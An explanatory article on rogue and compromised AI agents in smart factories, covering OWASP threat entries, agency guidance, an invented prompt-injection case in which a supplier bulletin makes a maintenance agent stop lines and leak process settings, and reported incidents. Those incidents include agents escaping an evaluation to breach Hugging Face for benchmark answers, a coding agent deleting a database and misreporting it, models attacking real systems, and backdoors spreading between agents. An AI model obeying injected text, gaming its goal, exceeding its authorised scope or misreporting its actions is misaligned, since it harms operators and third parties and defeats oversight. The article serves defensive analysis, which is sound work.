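# Rogue and compromised AI agents in a smart factory: containment, policy constraints and red-teaming

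## AI agents in a smart factory, and the case of the shutdown

A smart factory is a plant whose machines, sensors and business software share data over a network, so that software can plan and adjust production and spot faults early. Since about 2025, some manufacturers have added AI agents to that software. An agent here is software in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools, such as a database query or a command to another program. Agents now schedule work, inspect parts, monitor machines for wear and propose new suppliers, and they pass results to one another.

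Such an agent also gives an attacker a new way into the plant. Anyone who alters its instructions or takes over its credentials can use every permission the operator gave it. The agent can then stop production or send data out of the company through actions that each look like ordinary work. *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat catalogue from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists this danger as T13, "Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems".

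### Agents and multi-agent systems

A language model by itself turns text into text. A developer turns the model into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary software that runs in a loop. The software gives the model a goal, a record of the steps so far and a list of tools. The model returns a request that names one of the tools and gives the input values for it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit. For example, an agent that looks after a pump might fetch a month of vibration readings, compare them with the manufacturer's limits and open a work order.

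OWASP counts planning, memory and tool use as an agent's core capabilities. Products range from those in which a programmer has fixed the sequence of steps in advance to those in which the model determines every step through its own reasoning.

An agent's tools and accounts determine what it can do to the world more than its model does. The Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) makes this point in a 2026 guide to agentic AI, written with five partner agencies including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The guide treats an agent's privileges as the direct measure of its risk and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

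A second weakness is that the record the software gives the model presents the operator's instructions and the documents the agent has fetched as the same kind of text. The model cannot reliably tell them apart. Anyone who can add text to a document the agent will read can therefore try what security researchers call prompt injection, which means hiding instructions there so that the agent follows them as if they came from its operator.

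A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages, share data or delegate tasks to one another. According to OWASP, its architecture differs from a single agent's only in that the agents communicate and, optionally, a coordinating agent hands out subtasks. The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting an agent to its tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol is a standard for connecting agents to each other.

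*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) names four typical agent roles. A planner delegates work, an executor calls tools, a verifier judges other agents' output without changing it, and a refiner rewrites that output. A compromised refiner can therefore insert a bad result, while a compromised verifier can only let one through. Some agents also create sub-agents for particular tasks, as ASD's ACSC points out, so an operator cannot always count the agents in a system from its design documents.

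### The layers of a factory

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, as opposed to the information technology used in offices. Engineers usually map both with the Purdue Model, which arranges them in levels from the sensors on a machine up to the company's business network. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, with seven partner bodies, published guidance on AI in OT that gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level.

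| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance loads |
| 2: local supervision | Screens and supervisory software through which operators watch and steer a line | Models that warn of early signs of equipment trouble |
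| 3: site-wide supervision | The manufacturing execution system, and historians (databases of past readings) | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Business and corporate systems | Agents and language models for business processes; analysis of data from the plant |

An order for five thousand parts shows how the levels connect. It starts in the business software at level 4. The manufacturing execution system (MES), which schedules and records production, assigns the order a time and sends it to a line. Supervisory software at level 2 loads the settings for that part. A controller at level 1 then holds each heater at its set temperature by reading a sensor and switching the heater on and off. A safety system, which runs on separate equipment, brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the normal controls command.

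CISA and ASD's ACSC place predictive models, which turn readings into outputs such as a probability of failure, mostly at levels 0 to 3. They place language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. Several of the risks the agencies list help explain the split. A language model can fabricate a plausible reading or explanation, its decisions are hard to audit, and an AI system may miss the strict timing that control requires. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", and they want operators to limit active control by AI unless a person is in the loop.

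The agencies give a modest example of good practice, in which a predictive maintenance system has read-only access to OT data and makes recommendations about downtime, while operators and engineers monitor its output. They also prefer designs that push data out of the OT network over designs that give an AI system a persistent connection into it.

### Factories that already run agents

Some plants had gone further before that guidance appeared. The most fully described is the appliance maker Midea's washing-machine factory in Jingzhou, central China. Fourteen agents there cover 38 tasks and message one another, and a dispatcher that Midea calls the "factory brain" coordinates them. The agents work on energy, production, quality control, operations and maintenance, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Home Appliance Giant Midea Receives World's First AI Agent Factory Certification*.

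These agents direct factory equipment as well as give advice. KrASIA's *Midea's AI agent factory signals a new model for global manufacturing* describes a humanoid robot that carries a moulded washing-machine drum to an inspection station. The quality control agent receives the measurements and generates a work order. If the drum has defects, the system coordinates with the process and maintenance agents to adjust the injection-moulding machine's settings. At another station, a planning agent works with a robot that fastens dryer covers. The system recognises the dryer model from camera images and changes the screw-tightening program to match. All About Industries reports that the agents also dispatch robots and tell a cobot, a robot built to work beside people, how tightly to fasten a particular screw.

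Settings of this kind belong to levels 1 and 2 of the Purdue Model, well below the levels where the agencies expect to find language models. The danger depends on details that KrASIA does not give. Most bad instructions from an agent would do less harm if the controller rejected values outside a tested range, or if an engineer had to confirm each change, but KrASIA mentions neither safeguard. It also refers to "industrial large model inference engines" without explaining how much a language model decides. The reported gains are large (an initial quality check fell from 15 minutes to about 30 seconds), but they do not show whether the system is secure. Neither does the factory's "world's first" certificate, which came from an agency that certifies records.

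Midea (2026) announced in June that it had divided the Jingzhou model into 12 modules for use in factories abroad, and it is now selling the approach. The financial motive is clear. Yicai Global's *China’s Manufacturers Take AI From Office to Factory Floor for Bigger Savings* puts Midea's savings from AI of all kinds at about 180 million yuan in 2024, with 900 million expected for 2026. The same article describes supply-chain agents that assess disruptions such as typhoons and propose other sources of supply, which takes much less authority than placing orders.

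In the process industries, agents already have direct control. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that several coordinated agents "directly and autonomously control" the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents and evaluated their reliability on a simulator of the plant. It then integrated them with its existing control system, so that the plant's safety functions could still be used, and extended their control in three phases. Initial results include a 10 to 15% cut in the use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gas, and a cut of about 5% in power use.

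Unlike the agents defined above, the Fadhili agents use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, rather than a language model. They act on process measurements, so a sentence hidden in a document would have no effect on them, though false sensor readings might. The Fadhili case shows that an operator will give coordinated AI agents control of a physical process after staged testing, but it is weak evidence about agents that read text.

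Other named projects are more advisory. NVIDIA (2026) published a blueprint for others to build on, in which coordinated agents investigate production issues such as a failed circuit board. The automation company Rockwell uses AI ranging from long-established machine learning to new agentic systems at its Singapore plant, according to IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026).

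The share of Chinese industrial enterprises that deploy large models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited in China Daily's *AI powering China's industrial evolution*. The share that use them across several operational areas rose from 1.7% to 35%. These figures combine models with agents, and may count a chatbot in the sales office the same as an agent that tunes a machine, so they are weak evidence of how common agents are on the factory floor. The Chinese government also has a plan for AI in manufacturing, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that sets a target of 1,000 high-level industrial agents.

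### OWASP's entry T13

The threat table in version 1.1 of OWASP's document, from December 2025, defines T13 as malicious or compromised agents that "operate outside normal monitoring boundaries", where they carry out unauthorised actions or exfiltrate data (transfer it out of the organisation without authority). The entry also covers "infectious backdoors", through which one compromised agent spreads malicious logic to others.

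In a longer description later in the document, rogue agents infiltrate a multi-agent system and exploit its trust mechanisms, workflow dependencies or computing resources to manipulate decisions, corrupt data or overload the system. An adversary may introduce such an agent on purpose, or it may arise from a compromised component, and it can stay in a workflow unnoticed. This description does not mention the monitoring boundary, so the two texts leave some doubt about whether an agent that does harm while being monitored counts as rogue. Security writers also use "rogue" in several senses.

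Against T13 the table sets a short list of controls:

- policy constraints that restrict the agent's autonomy, meaning rules that something other than the agent's own model enforces;
- continuous monitoring of the agent's behaviour;
- controlled hosting environments, in which the operator governs the code, network access and credentials;
- regular red-teaming, in which an authorised team attacks the system to find its weaknesses;
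- monitoring of inputs and outputs for deviations.

OWASP offers the last three as ways to maintain an agent's integrity without cryptographic attestation, which would prove which software or model is running on a machine. The entry states that no attestation mechanism yet exists for language models.

A separate playbook in the document turns the list into steps. Before any attack, operators should authenticate and encrypt messages between agents, restrict which agents may talk to which, set quotas on each agent's activity and require several agents to approve critical decisions. Detection measures include searching for actions that one agent refused and another later approved. Once operators detect a rogue agent, they should isolate it along with its memory and communication history, revoke its privileges, and watch for its return under another identity. OWASP reports no test of how well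 any of these controls works, so the list is expert advice, and evidence for each item has to come from other sources.

The entry's scenarios come mostly from finance. In one, a rogue agent poses as a payment-approval agent and injects fraudulent transactions. In another, a rogue agent routes a fraudulent transaction through several low-privilege agents so that no single approval triggers a manual check. In a third, an infectious backdoor spreads through a financial system as agents read one another's outputs. The fourth, in which several rogue agents flood the system with tasks, is not specific to any industry. Another example, elsewhere in the document, is a compromised human-resources agent that grants fraudulent salary increases.

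The same mechanisms apply in a factory, with a stop request or a changed setting in place of a payment. An accountant can often reverse a fraudulent entry, but a plant cannot recover the hours lost while a line is stopped. NVIDIA cites a Siemens estimate that unplanned downtime costs the average large plant in the sectors surveyed $253 million a year.

### The example plant

The factory shutdown used to illustrate T13 from here on is an invented case with no source. Its parts resemble published warnings, which are also hypothetical. RTInsights' *Addressing the Hidden Security Risks of AI Agents in Industrial Operations* (2025) lists halting production lines among the things a compromised agent might do. Food Manufacturing's *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly of Agentic AI Security* describes a hypothetical procurement agent that connects to a compromised supplier platform and sends sensitive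 internal metrics to untrusted recipients.

The example plant makes plastic housings on two injection-moulding lines. Six language-model agents work alongside its staff. None can write to a controller or access the safety system. The manufacturing execution system (MES) accepts a stop request from the maintenance agent without waiting for a person to approve it, because a late stop can ruin a machine. The MES runs the line's normal stopping sequence and logs each request with the reason given. The plant's monitoring records the sender, recipient and time of messages to suppliers, but not the text.

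| Agent | What it reads | What it may do | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Messages from the other five agents; daily production targets | Assign tasks to the other agents; report to the shift manager | 3 |
| Scheduling | Customer orders, stock, state of both lines | Change the order and timing of jobs in the MES | 3 |
| Maintenance | Sensor data and process settings in the historian; supplier documents | Ask the MES to stop a line; send technical queries to approved suppliers | 3 |
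| Quality | Camera images, measurements, batch records | Put a batch on hold in the MES; ask the maintenance agent to check a machine | 3 |
| Energy | Power meters, electricity prices, the schedule | Adjust the building's heating and ventilation within set limits; ask the scheduling agent to move jobs | 3 |
| Purchasing | Stock, forecasts, supplier prices | Order from approved suppliers up to a fixed sum; ask a manager to approve anything larger | 4 |

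On a Monday morning a supplier of hydraulic pumps sends a revised service bulletin, which the maintenance agent reads, as it does every document from that supplier. An intruder in the supplier's systems has added instructions that a human reader would not notice, and the agent follows them as if they came from the plant. Over the next two days it asks the MES to stop line 1 three times and line 2 twice. It gives a reason each time that an engineer would accept, such as rising vibration in a pump or oil close to its temperature limit. The scheduling agent moves jobs back and forth between the lines, and the purchasing agent, which has received the same fault reports, orders spare pumps. The maintenance agent also sends the supplier technical questions about its pumps, each time including as background the melt temperatures, pressures and cycle times of the product then on the line, and the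 intruder collects this data. By Wednesday morning the plant has lost most of two shifts, several orders are late, and the intruder has the settings for four products.

The agent never exceeds the permissions in the table. The pump supplier is on the approved list, and stopping a line is part of the agent's job. Unlike the read-only maintenance system that CISA and ASD's ACSC describe, the agent can request a stop and query suppliers, and it reads documents from outside the company. The attack needs the documents to get in and those two powers to do damage. The plant had a sensible reason for granting each of them, which makes the case harder than one in which somebody was careless with access rights. The plant is not reckless by current standards either, since the agents at Jingzhou can change machine settings.

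Detection is difficult because the harmful actions run under the identity of a trusted agent. In a hypothetical case from ASD's ACSC, a malicious actor compromises a minor tool that a procurement agent uses and inherits the agent's broad privileges. The audit logs look legitimate, so the compromise is discovered late. In the example plant, an engineer who opened the MES log on Wednesday would find five authorised stops, each with a maintenance reason, and the record of supplier messages would list only an approved address and some times of day.

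## What counts as a rogue or compromised agent

An intruder caused the five stops at the example plant by hiding instructions in a pump bulletin, but the engineer cannot tell this from the MES log, because an agent with no attacker behind it could have left the same five entries. Security bodies disagree about whether to call such an agent rogue, and their definitions affect which incidents they count and which defences they recommend.

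### Four causes

A rogue agent is an agent inside the system that acts outside its authorised purpose, whatever the cause. Any of four causes could explain the log at the example plant:

- A planted agent is one that an attacker has put into the system. Someone with stolen credentials could add a seventh agent whose stop requests the MES accepts as the maintenance agent's.
- A compromised agent is a legitimate one whose instructions, memory, tools, model or credentials an attacker has altered or taken over. The pump bulletin does this to the maintenance agent.
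- A misaligned agent pursues a goal by means that its operator has forbidden or would forbid, with no attacker involved. If the plant judged the maintenance agent by the number of breakdowns, the agent might stop a line at the slightest vibration, because a machine that is standing still does not break down.
- A faulty agent makes mistakes. It might read an oil pressure in the wrong unit and conclude that a healthy pump is failing.

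"Compromised" describes what an attacker has done to an agent, and "rogue" describes what the agent does. A compromised agent can carry an attacker's instruction for months before acting on it, and an agent can go rogue without any tampering. If the maintenance agent mistakenly stops a line once, it is hardly rogue, because stopping a line for a suspected fault is its job. A faulty agent becomes rogue when its errors lead it to take actions that nobody assigned to it.

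Attackers have several ways to plant an agent. OWASP describes an attacker exploiting weak access controls to create a "shadow agent" that inherits legitimate credentials. ASD's ACSC warns of "squatting", in which someone publishes a malicious agent under a legitimate agent's name, or a similar one, and waits for an organisation to adopt it.

ASD's ACSC gives an example of misalignment in which an agent that must maximise a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the letter of its goal but defeats the goal's purpose. The AI developer Anthropic also describes models that pursue a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model. Both count as misalignment here because an attacker doesn't supply the goal in either case.

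Misaligned and faulty agents are harder to tell apart. According to OWASP, misaligned behaviour comes from the agent's reasoning about its goal, whereas a hallucination is closer to random error. A practical test is to correct the agent's mistaken belief and see whether its behaviour changes. The agent that misread the pressure will leave the line running once someone corrects the unit, but the agent that is avoiding breakdowns will keep stopping it.

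### How OWASP and the cyber agencies draw the line

OWASP's T13 covers only "malicious or compromised" agents, meaning cases where an attacker was involved at some point. Harm without an attacker falls under T7, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors". The two categories overlap, because the table describes T7 as arising "without direct malicious input" while a longer description of T7 includes attackers who use prompt injection.

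In December 2025 OWASP also released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a shorter list of the main risks for people who build and defend agents. Its last entry, ASI10, is "Rogue Agents". John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, presented the entry in January 2026 on a summary card labelled "Release Candidate". The card in Sotiropoulos (2026), *Agentic Security*, describes compromised or malicious agents that "deviate from intended goals, collude, self-replicate, or hijack workflows", acting as insider threats. This is close to T13, but a later slide in the same presentation is broader. It describes the agent as "misaligned or compromised" and includes behavioural drift among the possible causes, along with repeated injections and compromised components.

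Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) emphasised misalignment when they announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They summed up ASI10 as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gave the example of an incident at the software company Replit, in which a coding agent deleted a production database and then produced misleading reports about it. OWASP's accounts of the incident mention no attacker. Yet the threat catalogue from the same month lists it under supply chain attacks and attributes it partly to poor separation between test and production systems. OWASP had evidently not settled how to classify such a case.

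ASI10 also drops T13's phrase about operating outside normal monitoring boundaries. Sotiropoulos says only that the agent "may evade monitoring", so an agent that does harm while being monitored can count. According to *OWASP ASI10*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, a prompt injection or a tampered component may be the initial cause, but the agent's behaviour afterwards is what makes it rogue. On that reading, the maintenance agent falls under at least two entries, one for the initial compromise and ASI10 for its behaviour over the next two days.

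The "Rogue agents" passage in the 2026 guide from ASD's ACSC and its five partner agencies is narrower. It starts from a single compromised agent and lists ways an attacker might compromise it, including credential theft, supply chain tampering and manipulation of the model. The guide discusses specification gaming and deceptive agents in a different chapter, on behaviour risks.

| Cause | OWASP's T13 | OWASP's ASI10 | The agencies' "Rogue agents" passage |
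|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Yes | Yes | Not named, though identity spoofing is a listed route |
| Compromised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misaligned | No, mainly under T7 | Yes, in the slides and the announcement | No, under behaviour risks |
| Faulty | No | Partly, through "behavioural drift" and the Replit example | No, under accuracy and other risks |

These differences make incident counts hard to compare. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of documented agent failures, assigns OWASP's Top 10 codes to 451 records and gives 350 of them more than one code. Its rule for ASI10 requires harmful or deceptive behaviour outside the agent's intended function or authorised scope, and it includes agents that an adversary operates. An attack on a factory by a criminal's own agent would therefore count, even if none of the factory's agents had done anything wrong. To measure how often a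 plant's own agents go rogue, a researcher would have to exclude those records.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less authority tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. ASD's ACSC applies the term to its hypothetical procurement agent, whose privileges an intruder used to change contracts and approve payments. Another scenario in the guide fits the definition, although the guide presents it as a behaviour risk and does not use the term there. An agent that installs software updates has broad write access to the file system, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether the insider has the right to order it.

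Nobody has altered the update agent, and it may handle the next request correctly. The flaw is that a check tests the agent's authority instead of the requester's. A rogue agent, by contrast, departs from its purpose in its later actions, and may do so without a request from anyone.

The example plant has both problems. The pump supplier may send bulletins but has no authority to stop a line, so the intruder used the maintenance agent's authority. The MES checked only that the request came from that agent. The hidden instruction also stayed in the agent's record and shaped its actions for two days, which makes the agent compromised as well. If the plant had checked who was behind each stop request, the first attempt might have failed. The same check would not catch an agent that stops lines to keep its breakdown figures low, because nobody else is behind the request.

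*From Thinker to Society* (2026), a survey of agent security, distinguishes the confused deputy from tool abuse, in which an attacker uses an agent's legitimate tools for a malicious end without exploiting any gap in privileges. The pump questions that carried the plant's process settings to the intruder come close to tool abuse, because the tool was meant for sending technical questions to that supplier.

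An older classification for factories, from Karnouskos's *Industrial Agents Cybersecurity* (2015), sorts threats by who misuses whom: the host computer misuses the agent, the agent misuses the host, one agent misuses another, or the underlying infrastructure misuses either. The software agents of that time did not run on language models, and some of them moved from machine to machine. Karnouskos assumed malice throughout, so the scheme does not cover misaligned or faulty agents. It gives more prominence than T13 to one danger: whoever controls the host can copy an agent, replace it or feed it false data while the agent's own code stays intact. A plant that rents computing power for its agents is trusting the provider not to do this.

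In 2024, the security company Trend Micro came closer to classifying rogue AI by cause, asking who caused the behaviour and whether it was accidental or deliberate. This approach distinguishes an attacker's work from an accident but not a misaligned agent from a faulty one, a difference that is central to the incidents of 2026.

### Three incidents

In 2025 an attacker altered the code repository of Amazon's Q agent for the programming tool VS Code, inserting an instruction meant to wipe the user's system. Amazon published the altered version without noticing. According to OWASP, the altered version affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it, but the instruction did not run as intended.

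This was a compromised agent, a genuine Amazon product whose instructions an attacker had changed before users installed it. A check of the publisher's identity would have found nothing wrong, so it was not a planted agent. OWASP records no rogue behaviour by the agent, because the attacker's instruction failed. OWASP classes the case as a supply chain compromise in its threat catalogue and as tool misuse in its Top 10 announcement, which is reasonable if the first describes how the instruction got in and the second describes what it was supposed to do.

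The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is harder to classify. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with their safeguards deliberately reduced. According to OpenAI's later report, summarised in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026), the agents left the boundaries of the evaluation, compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face's systems. An internal research model drove most of the activity. The apparent aim was to obtain the answers to the benchmark that the agent was working on (Smith, *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*).

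Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI and Hugging Face agree on the core of the story, but the timeline is disputed. Smith cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took several days to connect its agent with the attack. OpenAI replied that the report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

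For OpenAI this was a misaligned agent, because no outsider had altered it and it was pursuing its assigned task by means far outside the test. For Hugging Face it was an intruder. The category therefore depends on which organisation is classifying the agent, and a factory could be in either position. The registry's phrase about agents operated by an adversary does not quite fit either, because nobody at OpenAI had ordered an attack on Hugging Face.

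Anthropic has reported incidents in which its Claude models acted against real systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked third parties' systems. One outside partner had built all of these evaluations.

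The models' false belief that they were in a simulation cannot fully explain their actions, at least for Claude Mythos 5. In a check much like the test of correcting the mistaken belief, Anthropic altered the record of the run so that it pointed more plainly to a real environment. The model went on attacking, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. Anthropic calls the models' actions misaligned. The Next Web roughly takes the view that these were faulty agents, with the fault in the set-up, and says that the cause was not a model deciding to break out.

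It also describes them as narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, in some cases tried to stop the task, and never hid evidence or coordinated with other agents. These incidents had two causes, a misconfigured network and a model that carried on when it had reason to stop. Removing either one might have prevented the harm, and a classification that allows only one cause per incident would leave out the other.

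All three cases come from software development and AI testing, not factories, and in both 2026 cases the models were carrying out hacking exercises. The cases provide little evidence of how often a maintenance agent would behave this way, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

### Containment without knowing the cause

If companies with full access to their own logs need weeks to explain an incident, a plant manager cannot wait for the explanation before limiting the damage. Arguably, the manager does not need to wait, because the harm an agent can do depends on what its permissions let it reach and change. Those permissions are the same whether an attacker, a badly chosen goal or a misread number causes its next action. The same limits should therefore contain all four kinds of rogue agent.

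*Sapien* (2026), a paper on a policy engine for agents, similarly defines rogue actions as inappropriate tool calls that diverge from the user's intent, whether an attacker triggers them or they arise spontaneously. A component that checks tool calls can apply this definition because it doesn't require access to the motive behind a call.

Suppose the example plant lets the MES accept one stop per line in any three days without approval, and sends any further request to the shift manager. The compromised maintenance agent then gets two of its five stops automatically and has to justify the other three to the manager. The result is the same if the agent is protecting its breakdown figures or misreading a pressure. It is also the same for a planted agent, provided that the MES counts stops per line. If it counted them per agent, a planted seventh agent would get its own allowance. The drawback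 is that a genuine second fault must wait for the manager while the machine keeps running.

The argument is weakest for agents that adapt. An agent that misreads a pressure will keep making the same request, however often the MES holds it. An attacker who finds that stops are limited can switch to the supplier queries, or save the two automatic stops for the hours when they delay the most orders. The limit still caps the number of stops, but each one causes a larger loss. Limits based on the average cost of a mistaken stop will therefore be too loose for an attacker.

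Hugging Face's case also shows that the harm an agent can do depends on what it can reach in practice, not only on its permissions. OpenAI's agents had no permission to enter another company's systems, but they got in through weaknesses in the barriers. A more skilful and persistent agent can reach more, and an agent can be persistent without an attacker. *Sapien* cites a browsing agent that got a "not found" message during a search, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

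Limits designed to contain an agent's mistakes may fail against an agent that is looking for a way around them, but limits that hold against the second kind of agent will also hold against the first. Plant operators who cannot tell in advance which kind they will face have to design for the second and accept some delay in ordinary work.

The two AI companies' responses fit this. Anthropic built a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, to recognise when a model aggressively probes a test environment or unexpectedly has internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. An unexpected connection triggers it whether the model broke out or an engineer misconfigured the network. OpenAI states that its production guardrails would have detected the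 Hugging Face incident as unsafe. The company responsible made that judgement after the event, but if it is right, a suitable control existed and was missing where the agents ran.

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but not which model was behind it. The disclosure still advised users to replace their access tokens, a precaution that makes sense against any intruder.

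Recovery is different, because whether a repair lasts depends on the cause. ASD's ACSC advises developers and vendors to build in versioning and rollback, so that a system can return to known good behaviour. Rolling back a misaligned agent may achieve nothing, since the earlier version has the same goal and will find the same shortcut. A planted agent has no good version to return to, so the factory has to revoke the agent's identity and find out how it got in. OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face intrusion addresses two separate causes, with tighter research infrastructure and changes to how it trains its models.

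At the example plant, staff could restore the maintenance agent from Sunday's backup, which predates the bulletin. The agent would then work normally until it read the bulletin again, since the bulletin would still be in the supplier documents folder.

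## How one compromised agent affects the others

The pump bulletin changed one agent's instructions, but the scheduling and purchasing agents added to the damage by reacting to that agent's stops and fault reports. The intruder had not altered the other two. They were working normally on false information and would have recovered once the stops and reports ended.

The attack would have been worse if the reports had also contained the intruder's instructions and the two agents had started to follow them. Both agents would then also have been compromised, and could have passed the instructions on even after the plant had repaired the maintenance agent. Misleading another agent is much easier than compromising it, but research on multi-agent systems often uses the same words for both.

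### Ways into an agent

An attacker first has to compromise one agent, or at least impersonate it. Several entries in OWASP's threat catalogue together cover all the methods in this table.

| Way in | What the attacker changes | At the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Text that the agent reads while it works | The supplier's pump bulletin |
| Tools | A tool's output, or the description that tells the agent what the tool does | A database tool that returns false vibration readings |
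| Memory | Notes that the agent keeps from one task to the next | A stored rule that treats a normal oil temperature as a fault |
| Supply chain | The model, plug-ins or standing instructions, before the operator installs them | A tampered update to the maintenance agent's software |
| Stolen credentials | Nothing in the agent itself | Stop requests that the MES accepts as the maintenance agent's |

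A false memory can do harm long after the attacker has left. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker keeps repeating a false pricing rule to a travel-booking agent until its memory lists chartered flights as free. The agent may then apply that rule to anyone's later bookings.

An attacker who steals an agent's credential doesn't need the agent itself. OWASP describes an attacker who finds an agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and acts under the agent's identity until the operator revokes the token. A model that resists suspicious instructions offers no protection against this attack, because the attacker never sends the model anything.

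Tampering with a shared component can compromise many agents at once. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) points out that an attack can reach a whole population of agents through common distribution, without spreading from agent to agent. If all six agents at the example plant run on the same model, a hidden flaw in that model could affect all six, and limiting the messages between them would not prevent this.

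### Ways from one agent to the next

A compromised agent can affect the others most directly through the messages it sends. The purchasing agent has good reason to act on a fault report from the maintenance agent, since reporting faults is part of that agent's job. Authenticating and encrypting messages, as OWASP recommends, can confirm that the report came from the maintenance agent and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that it is true. The attacker also doesn't need access to the channel between the agents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the compromised agent itself relays the attack through its normal means of communication.

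A delegated task carries more authority than a message between equals. The same survey describes systems whose sub-agents carry out a coordinator's instructions without checking them independently. Suppose the coordinator at the example plant accepted a false fault report and told the scheduling agent to clear line 1. The scheduling agent would receive a normal order from its coordinator, with no sign that the bulletin had prompted it.

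*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, describes the same pattern in control-flow hijacking attacks. Outside content enters the system, and trusted agents relay it until it reaches an agent that can run code or send email. Each handover looks valid to the agent that receives it. The violation is clear only to someone who can trace the instruction back to its origin.

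A compromised agent can keep affecting the others through shared memory even after it has been repaired. If the agents share a log and a compromised maintenance agent writes in it that a pump on line 2 is unreliable, the scheduling agent might avoid line 2 for weeks after the plant repairs the maintenance agent.

Agents also build on one another's reasoning. An agent that receives a report explaining why a pump is failing may start from the report's conclusion instead of checking the sensor data. Errors can spread this way even without an attacker. In an example from OWASP, one agent mistakes a suspicious transaction for a legitimate one, and later agents validate the mistake and act on it. At the example plant, the coordinator might take the order for spare pumps as independent confirmation of the fault, although the order was based on the same false report.

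### The "infectious backdoor"

OWASP refers readers to *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) for more on the "infectious backdoors" in T13, which pass from one agent to the next. The survey uses "backdoor" to mean a trigger that an attacker inserts during training. The agent behaves normally until it meets the trigger, then produces what the attacker chose. The survey applies the phrase "infectious backdoor" to BLAST, a method that implants a backdoor in one agent and uses that agent to influence the reasoning of others.

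*BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested a setting quite different from OWASP's scenario. It used teams of programs that had learned by reinforcement learning to play the combat game StarCraft and a pursuit game. The researchers retrained one program in each team, rewarding it for bringing its teammates closer to losing positions and for leading them into poor moves. The retrained program played normally until a nearby enemy unit made a particular sequence of movements, and then it began to sabotage the team's play.

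The teammates never had a backdoor. The altered player misled them, much as the maintenance agent misled its colleagues. These programs also had no written reasoning to pass on. BLAST is therefore good evidence that one bad member can make a team fail, but it provides no evidence that malicious logic copies itself from agent to agent.

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-spreading attack on language-model agents in a controlled testbed with five models. A single message started the attack. The compromise survived restarts and spread to new agents that the victim interacted with, without further action by the attacker. These results show that OWASP's scenario is technically possible, although the source OWASP cites does not establish this.

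### A simple model of spread

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease with the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. For agents, R is the expected number of new compromises that each compromised agent causes:

R = number of contacts × chance that a contact accepts

If each compromised agent contacts three clean agents and has a 0.4 chance of compromising each one, it compromises 1.2 agents on average (R = 1.2). Those lead to 1.44 more, and the compromise tends to grow. With two contacts, R is 0.8, the next steps shrink to 0.64 and 0.51, and the compromise tends to die out. A plant can therefore slow the spread by reducing contacts between agents as well as by making them harder to persuade.

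This model fits a plant with six agents poorly. The series 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … adds up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5, so even a compromise that dies out reaches five agents on average, counting the first. That sum assumes an unlimited number of clean agents. At the example plant, a compromised agent would soon contact others that were already compromised, so the true average would be lower. Chance also matters more in a small group. With three contacts, the probability that none accepts and the spread stops at once is 0.6³, or about 22%, even though R is 1.2.

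A more serious difficulty is that each contact in the model has only one chance to accept, whereas factory agents exchange messages all day. If every message had an independent 0.4 chance of success, a contact that received three messages would have a probability of 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78, of accepting. With two contacts, R would then be about 1.57 instead of 0.8. In practice the chances are probably not independent. An agent that has refused once may keep refusing, or it may accept when a second agent repeats the request.

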